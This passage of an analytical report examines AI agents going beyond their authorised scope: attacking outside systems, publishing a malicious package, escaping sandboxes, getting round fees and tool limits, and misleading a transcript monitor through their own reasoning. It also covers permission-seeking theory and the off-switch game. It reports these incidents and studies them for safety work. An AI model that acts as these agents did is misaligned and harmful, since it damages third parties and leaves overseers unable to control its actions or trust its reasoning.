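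When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. At that probability, an attack is justified only if the harm to a real company would be less than three times the gain from attacking a system in the exercise, so the model had reason to check first. Yet it questioned the company's ownership or its own permission in only 1.5% of the replays of key moments.

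Anthropic then changed what the model could see about the company and its permission to attack it.

| Information added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Notice from the target that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
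| Prohibition from the operator | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model already treated it as real. The notice from the target cut the more aggressive actions by nine-tenths and reading by a little over half. The operator's prohibition stopped all of these actions. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per version, so 2.1% is probably one replay, and small differences between rows mean little.

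Mythos 5 also responded to a clear instruction, but the effect faded over the next few turns. Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in its context, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. That fell to 55% with one turn between the reminder and the decision, 45% with two and 40% with three.

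An instruction doesn't become less valid after three turns, so weighing pros and cons doesn't explain this decline. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent actions make it more likely to continue in the same direction. The test may exaggerate how fast an instruction loses its effect in normal use. When Anthropic inserted the reminder further back, the context probably also showed the model carrying on as though nobody had sent it, which could suggest that the instruction didn't matter. However, Anthropic found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal-model incidents.

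In the OpenAI incident, one agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent mistook this for authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

### Exploration or persistence?

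Much of this behaviour was not strictly exploration. The internal research model was exploring when it tested whether the internet was real and when it scanned nearby systems for its lost target. Mythos 5 was mostly carrying out a plan. By action 69 of 1,881, it had decided to publish the package, and it spent most of the session trying to do so. It tried many ways round each obstacle but rarely reconsidered whether to pursue the plan.

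A bad plan can therefore start as a reasonable search and continue because the agent persists. The exploration threshold is lowest when a task looks impossible and stopping earns nothing, so even a tiny chance of success may seem worthwhile. If the agent also has many unused hours, it gives up little by trying, and possible harm is the only reason left to stop. An agent that underestimates that harm has almost no reason to reject a far-fetched path.

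The OpenAI incident fits this explanation. Before it began, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. METR found that agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Most already had the correct flag through a shortcut but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

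The scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents searching for solutions, while METR concludes that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. Either way, a mistaken belief about the scorer made the information seem far more valuable than it was.

A safe way to stop can change an agent's behaviour. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task after breaking its target, but a fault in the harness made the command fail. It tried to abort seven more times and eventually attacked somebody else's machine. Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty. In replays from the point where its target went down, the model used the command within four turns every time. In replays from a later point, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it used the command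 within ten turns only 40% of the time.

We can't count on agents to stop by themselves just because one did. The internal research model recognised a real company and ended its attack, and Anthropic first presented this as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance would be 43% within 100 actions and about 90% within 400. But if the same reasoning led the model to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

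### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic built simulated tests to compare models from the start of a task, because a replay begins with another model's actions already in context. One test reproduced a capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going outside its scope. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. Another test used coding and data tasks that an agent couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

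| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag test | Attempt to escape the sandbox in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst in the capture-the-flag test, and its successor was much better in both tests. However, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions more often than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but in Anthropic's own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried more often.

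The automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, and another model grades the results, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents would cause harm at work. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only when they had stated that the environment was simulated, and in these tests they were right. A model that attacks a company it has correctly recognised as fake may be safe around real ones, or it may decide too readily that its surroundings are fake, as Mythos 5 did. The test can't fully separate these explanations.

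Replays of the incidents also gave uneven results. Opus 5 always declined to take the next step when started from the point where Mythos 5 chose its plan, but it almost never declined when started from the point where the internal research model began attacking nearby systems. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining in about 75% to 85% of replays across the three main incidents.

Anthropic also reproduced a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models in the table attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating attacked in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that training can teach an agent to succeed by any available means, though OpenAI's model was trained differently and faced a more complex situation.

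Training can also teach an agent when to give up. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are impossible because of a legitimate obstacle, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one candidate for Mythos 5 on early versions of these tasks. It released another candidate, trained without them and with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake.

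A later experiment supports that judgement. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 that averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Further training with a wider set of alignment tasks lowered the average to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. The comparison used 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in everyday use.

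### Beyond cybersecurity tests

Seven runs are too few to estimate how often a model goes beyond its scope. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts more widely and found no other incident as severe, but most of those runs had different tasks and access. Each known incident also involved an instruction to break into something. A coding agent fixing a spreadsheet has no such instruction and normally works with safeguards that these tests left out.

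Those safeguards can make a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In that test, ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could reduce the rate of compromise more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filter in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions during its incident and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's.

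Biased reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic showed it only messages and tool calls, without the reasoning.

The sandbox tests used software engineering, data and infrastructure tasks, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) adds milder cases from tests and the company's own work. In some, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. In others, it got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, or used link-shortening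 services to avoid its web tool's limits. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) gives a false police tip and visa forms as examples.

Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. But they are more like the choices an agent faces in ordinary work, where the next page may require a payment or a form may go to a real official. An agent that considers only how long a path will take will treat a fee or an access rule as another obstacle to get around, even when its principals would want it to stop.

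## Should an agent decide for itself or ask?

An agent often reaches the limit of its scope partway through a task. The settings it needs may be in a folder nobody mentioned, or the figure it is looking for may be in a paid database. The agent can go ahead, turn back or ask. On one view, crossing the limit is a drawback like any other, and the agent should go ahead if the expected gain outweighs it. On the other view, no expected gain justifies crossing the limit without permission.

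### The case for priced limits

People rarely write down everything an agent may do. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program in one folder, and a settings file in the next folder might explain the fault. Opening the file takes a minute and has a 20% chance of saving an hour, so it saves a net 11 minutes on average, and it is very unlikely to hurt anyone. An agent that treats the folder as a fixed limit either loses those 11 minutes or interrupts the user with a question whose answer is almost certainly yes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) makes the related point that models should use judgement because they meet situations their instructions don't address.

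Fixed limits are also hard to apply when an agent is unsure what a command will do. Almost any command has some small chance of reaching outside the agent's scope, for example because a script contacts a server the agent didn't know about. An agent that refused every such command could hardly work. It has to decide how likely a crossing must be before it stops, which is much like weighing the harm of a crossing against the benefit of continuing.

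Defenders of fixed limits can reply that their agent only has to judge whether an action is permitted, and can ask if it has a reasonable doubt. It never has to weigh that doubt against what it would gain by crossing the limit, so it gets no extra leeway when a path looks promising.

### The case for fixed limits

A limit that an agent may cross for a set penalty works only if the agent's estimates are good, and rare mistakes can outweigh many correct decisions. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 probes outside its scope. Ten would each do 100,000 minutes of damage, and the other 990 would each save 20 minutes. The agent recognises nine of the ten dangerous probes and runs everything else. It saves 19,800 minutes and causes 100,000 minutes of damage, although it judged 999 of the 1,000 probes correctly. To save time overall, on average, it would have to recognise more than 98% of the dangerous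 probes. If each accident did only 10,000 minutes of damage, the same agent would save 9,800 minutes overall, so this argument applies mainly to severe harm.

The errors are probably also biased toward the agent's own plan. An agent tends to consider leaving its scope when the permitted paths have failed, and in the 2026 incidents agents in that position misread evidence in favour of their plans. Giving harm more weight doesn't stop an agent that has persuaded itself the chance of harm is zero.

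An accurate estimate of a path's expected value doesn't determine who should decide whether to explore it. A house guest may correctly conclude that reading the host's letters would do no damage, but the guest still needs permission. The expected-value calculation also weighs the user's gain against a loss to a stranger who never agreed to the exchange. If the user gives permission, the agent still lacks the stranger's consent, but a person who can be held responsible has accepted the risk.

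A ban is easier to enforce than a penalty the agent weighs against its expected gain, because a harness can block every write outside a folder without an estimate of that gain. A defender of penalties could still let the principals set them high enough to work like bans. The principals might tell the agent to treat any use of credentials it wasn't given as a 1% chance of losing 100,000 minutes. That adds an expected loss of 1,000 minutes, more than an ordinary probe could gain.

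### Combining the two

A mixed design lets the agent use the exploration threshold to decide which reversible probes to run within its scope, and requires it to ask permission for any other probe. The designer still has to decide what counts as reversible. For example, an agent can undo a file edit by restoring a backup, but it can't undo reading someone's private messages.

Claude Code has a version of this design called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a separate classifier that checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If a call is blocked, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions individually again. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to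 an outside location, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. But the classifier isn't reliable enough to replace the agent's own restraint. It missed 12% of synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

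### When a question is worth asking

Suppose an agent can ask someone who knows whether a probe would do harm, and the question costs a minutes. With probability 1 − q the probe is safe, and the agent runs it for an average gain of pG − c. With probability q the person says no, and the agent stays on its default path. The expected value of asking is

(1 − q)(pG − c) − a

Running the probe without asking is worth pG − c − qH, as before. Asking is better when

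q(H − pG + c) > a

The term in brackets is what a refusal saves when the probe is dangerous: the harm, less the net gain the agent gives up.

In the example of the ten-minute sample on the only copy of the archive, the method would save 300 minutes if it worked, and corruption would lose 100,000 minutes. If the method has a 50% chance of working and asking takes five minutes, asking is better than proceeding when q is above 5/99,860, or about 0.005%.

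Asking must also be better than skipping the probe. Here it is, as long as q is below about 96%, because a safe probe is worth 140 minutes on average and asking takes only five. An agent with nobody to ask should skip the probe once q passes 0.14%. Asking therefore prevents accidents when q is below 0.14%, and lets the agent run safe probes it would otherwise skip when q is higher.

| Harm in minutes | Chance of harm above which asking beats proceeding | Chance above which to skip the probe if nobody can answer |
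|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.58% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.014% |

An agent can rarely estimate risks this small, so it should ask whenever the possible harm is severe, unless it has a definite reason to rule the harm out, such as a backup or read-only access. Weighing the risk against the time spent asking then leads to much the same behaviour as a fixed limit. But if the worst outcome is no worse than losing about 145 minutes, this agent should never ask, while a fixed limit might still require it to.

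An agent often shouldn't ask about very unlikely paths. When q is small, asking is worthwhile only if pG − c is more than a, which here requires p to be above 5%. If the method has a 4% chance of working, the agent should run the sample only if the risk is below 0.002%, and otherwise drop the idea without asking.

Whether asking is worthwhile depends largely on what the agent does while it waits. If it sits idle for three hours, it loses more time than the 140 minutes the probe is worth. If it sends the question early and works on something else, the time lost may stay close to five minutes.

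### The off-switch game

The same calculation appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a machine might have reason to let people switch it off. A robot tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what the human wants. It can take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait and let the human decide. A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the uncertainty explicit by having Nature draw U from a probability distribution, with only the human learning the result.

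If U is the utility of the robot's action, waiting for the human is worth E[max(U, 0)] to the robot. Deciding alone is worth the larger of E[U] and 0, which is never more than the value of waiting. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that its action is worth 100 and a 10% chance that it is worth −500. Acting at once is worth 90 − 50 = 40. Waiting is worth 90, because the human would stop the bad action. The difference of 50 is the expected value of perfect information. The result is therefore an application of Good's theorem in which the human's decision gives the robot the information without any loss of utility.

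The robot gains nothing from waiting if it is certain about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore argue for building machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Their result also assumes that the human is at least somewhat rational, and critics have focused on this assumption.

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, waiting is worth 90 − 140e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 36%. If the robot gives the action a 99% chance of being good, acting is worth 94 and waiting is worth 99 − 104e, so it should wait only if e is below 4.8%. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the more reliable the human must be for waiting to be the better choice.

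*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its off switch when the human is fully rational. When the human's rationality is limited, the robot defers only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't always enough, since the robot with 99% confidence is still slightly uncertain but doesn't defer.

This is a serious weakness if the robot is overconfident. Suppose the true chance that an action is good is 90%, the robot believes it is 99%, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 94 and waiting about 89, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 40 and waiting 76. Given the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found, an agent's willingness to defer shouldn't depend entirely on its own estimates. The game also includes only one human's utility, so it gives the robot no reason to protect a stranger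 whom that human is willing to harm.

### An agent that calculates the value of a question

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that use a similar rule to decide when to ask users what they want. The model lists possible user intentions and gives each a probability. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers, revises its probabilities after each one and calculates how much better its best action would be on average. It then subtracts the burden on the user and asks the question with the highest remaining value. If no question is worth the burden, the agent takes the action it currently rates best.

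The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. In one guessing game, the model identified an animal from a list of 100 for a reward of 1. In the other, it chose a diagnosis from 15 diseases, using real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10. In the flight task, the model saw a traveller's last five choices and predicted which of three new flights the traveller would prefer. For the shopping task, the researchers removed details from requests, so "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt".

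A common alternative is to ask questions until the model's confidence reaches a fixed level, but this ignores how much a correct answer is worth. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, and naming the right animal is worth 1 while the right diagnosis is worth 10, a question has to raise the chance of a correct answer by at least five percentage points for the animal but only half a point for the diagnosis.

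The table shows Gemini's net reward on the guessing games. The researchers tried nine settings for the competing methods and kept the best one at each cost, while their own method needed no tuning.

| Cost per question | Best competing method | Its reward | Reward with the value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
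| 0.05 | ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues report that their rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across all the tasks. It lost at the two highest costs in the table. The agent could always have earned about 0 by asking nothing, so a reward of −0.96 means it asked questions that weren't worth their cost. Poor probability estimates may explain this. The models were reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diagnoses, where the larger reward makes any overestimate of a question's value more harmful.

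The rule also accounts for only the next question. With 100 equally likely animals, a yes-or-no answer raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, a gain of 0.01. If each question reduces the reward by 0.05, an agent that followed the rule exactly would give up before asking its first question. Yet seven good questions would identify the animal and reduce the reward by 0.35 in total, leaving 0.65. An agent that judges weak tests one at a time also gives up too early.

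These experiments support asking users about their preferences when the agent knows how much each question burdens them, which it doesn't with real users. Dong and colleagues assumed that every question is equally burdensome, but a tenth interruption may annoy a user far more than the first, and some questions require people to reveal private information. Their tasks also don't involve permission. A wrong guess gives the user a worse flight or shirt but doesn't damage anyone else's property.

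### How often agents ask, and how carefully people answer

In its study of half a million Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. About 12% of its stops were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. Asking more on harder tasks is a good sign, but the figures don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary.

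Users require fewer approvals as they gain experience. New users let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as evidence that experienced users monitor the work and step in when necessary. Monitoring can replace approval when a mistake is easy to undo, but not for actions such as sending an email, which a later interruption can't reverse.

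When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, users say yes 97% of the time. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

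The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The comparison with the classifier covers only missed dangers, so a filter that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its product needs fewer interruptions. Still, 13.6% is so far from reliable oversight that only a very large error would change the conclusion.

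We can put these figures into the rule for asking. If a person catches a dangerous probe with probability d and never refuses a safe one, asking beats proceeding when

qd(H − pG + c) > a

For the archive, an agent with a perfect reviewer should ask when the risk is between 0.005% and 96%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of dangerous probes, that range shrinks to between 0.037% and about 0.16%. Above 0.16%, the agent should skip the sample without asking, because approval from such a reviewer is weak evidence of safety. If the reviewer catches only 5%, asking is useful only between about 0.10% and 0.14%.

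Each prompt may therefore make the answers to later ones less reliable. If an agent asks only before irreversible actions, and those make up 0.8% of what it does, it needs to ask about four questions in a run of 500 actions instead of 500. People also seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably reflected preferences rather than danger, but they show that users don't approve everything by reflex. An agent would probably get a better answer by explaining what it wants to try and what could go wrong than by showing only the command.

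Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, arguing that such rules would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The experiment supports that view for routine commands, but it doesn't show that approval is useless before a rare and serious command.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. An older version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and finds that it has deleted all the files. Under that version, a model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask when appropriate.

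The October 2026 version is more specific about side effects. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user well beyond what the request implies, or that harm others beyond what social norms allow. This is close to the mixed design, since the model has to ask only about serious side effects.

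OpenAI also moved the principle on side effects from the "root" level, which no instruction can override, to a level where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but reports an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes little practical difference, because users could already give such permission. The change does not resolve the earlier objection about harm to strangers, because the user can accept a risk that falls on someone else. Other rules in the Spec, including its absolute prohibitions, still apply.

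The Spec always requires the model to cooperate when authorised people pause, correct or shut it down, and to accept that its judgement can be wrong even when it is confident. This avoids the weakness in the off-switch game, where a sufficiently confident robot stops deferring to humans. The model also may not get round a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly, so a blocked agent may take another route only if it respects the restriction.

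Another root-level rule requires the model to treat its side effects as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. Under this rule, an agent in Mythos 5's position couldn't justify publishing a malicious package by estimating a 5% chance that the target was real. Mowshowitz points out that the rule should cover direct effects as well as side effects.

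The Spec tells the model to carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat them. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the plausible meanings when it can and ask for clarification when necessary. In one example, a user who once asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. The model should ask whether the user intends an exception, rather than order the cake immediately or refuse. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

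Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Relying on character leaves more to the model's judgement, which helps in situations nobody foresaw, but model judgement also failed in the 2026 incidents. Explicit rules are easier to check, but the people writing them have to anticipate the cases that matter.

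Neither kind of document controls behaviour by itself. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but it also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions when training the released version of Mythos 5. That penalty is safe only if the training process can distinguish needless questions from ones that would have prevented harm.
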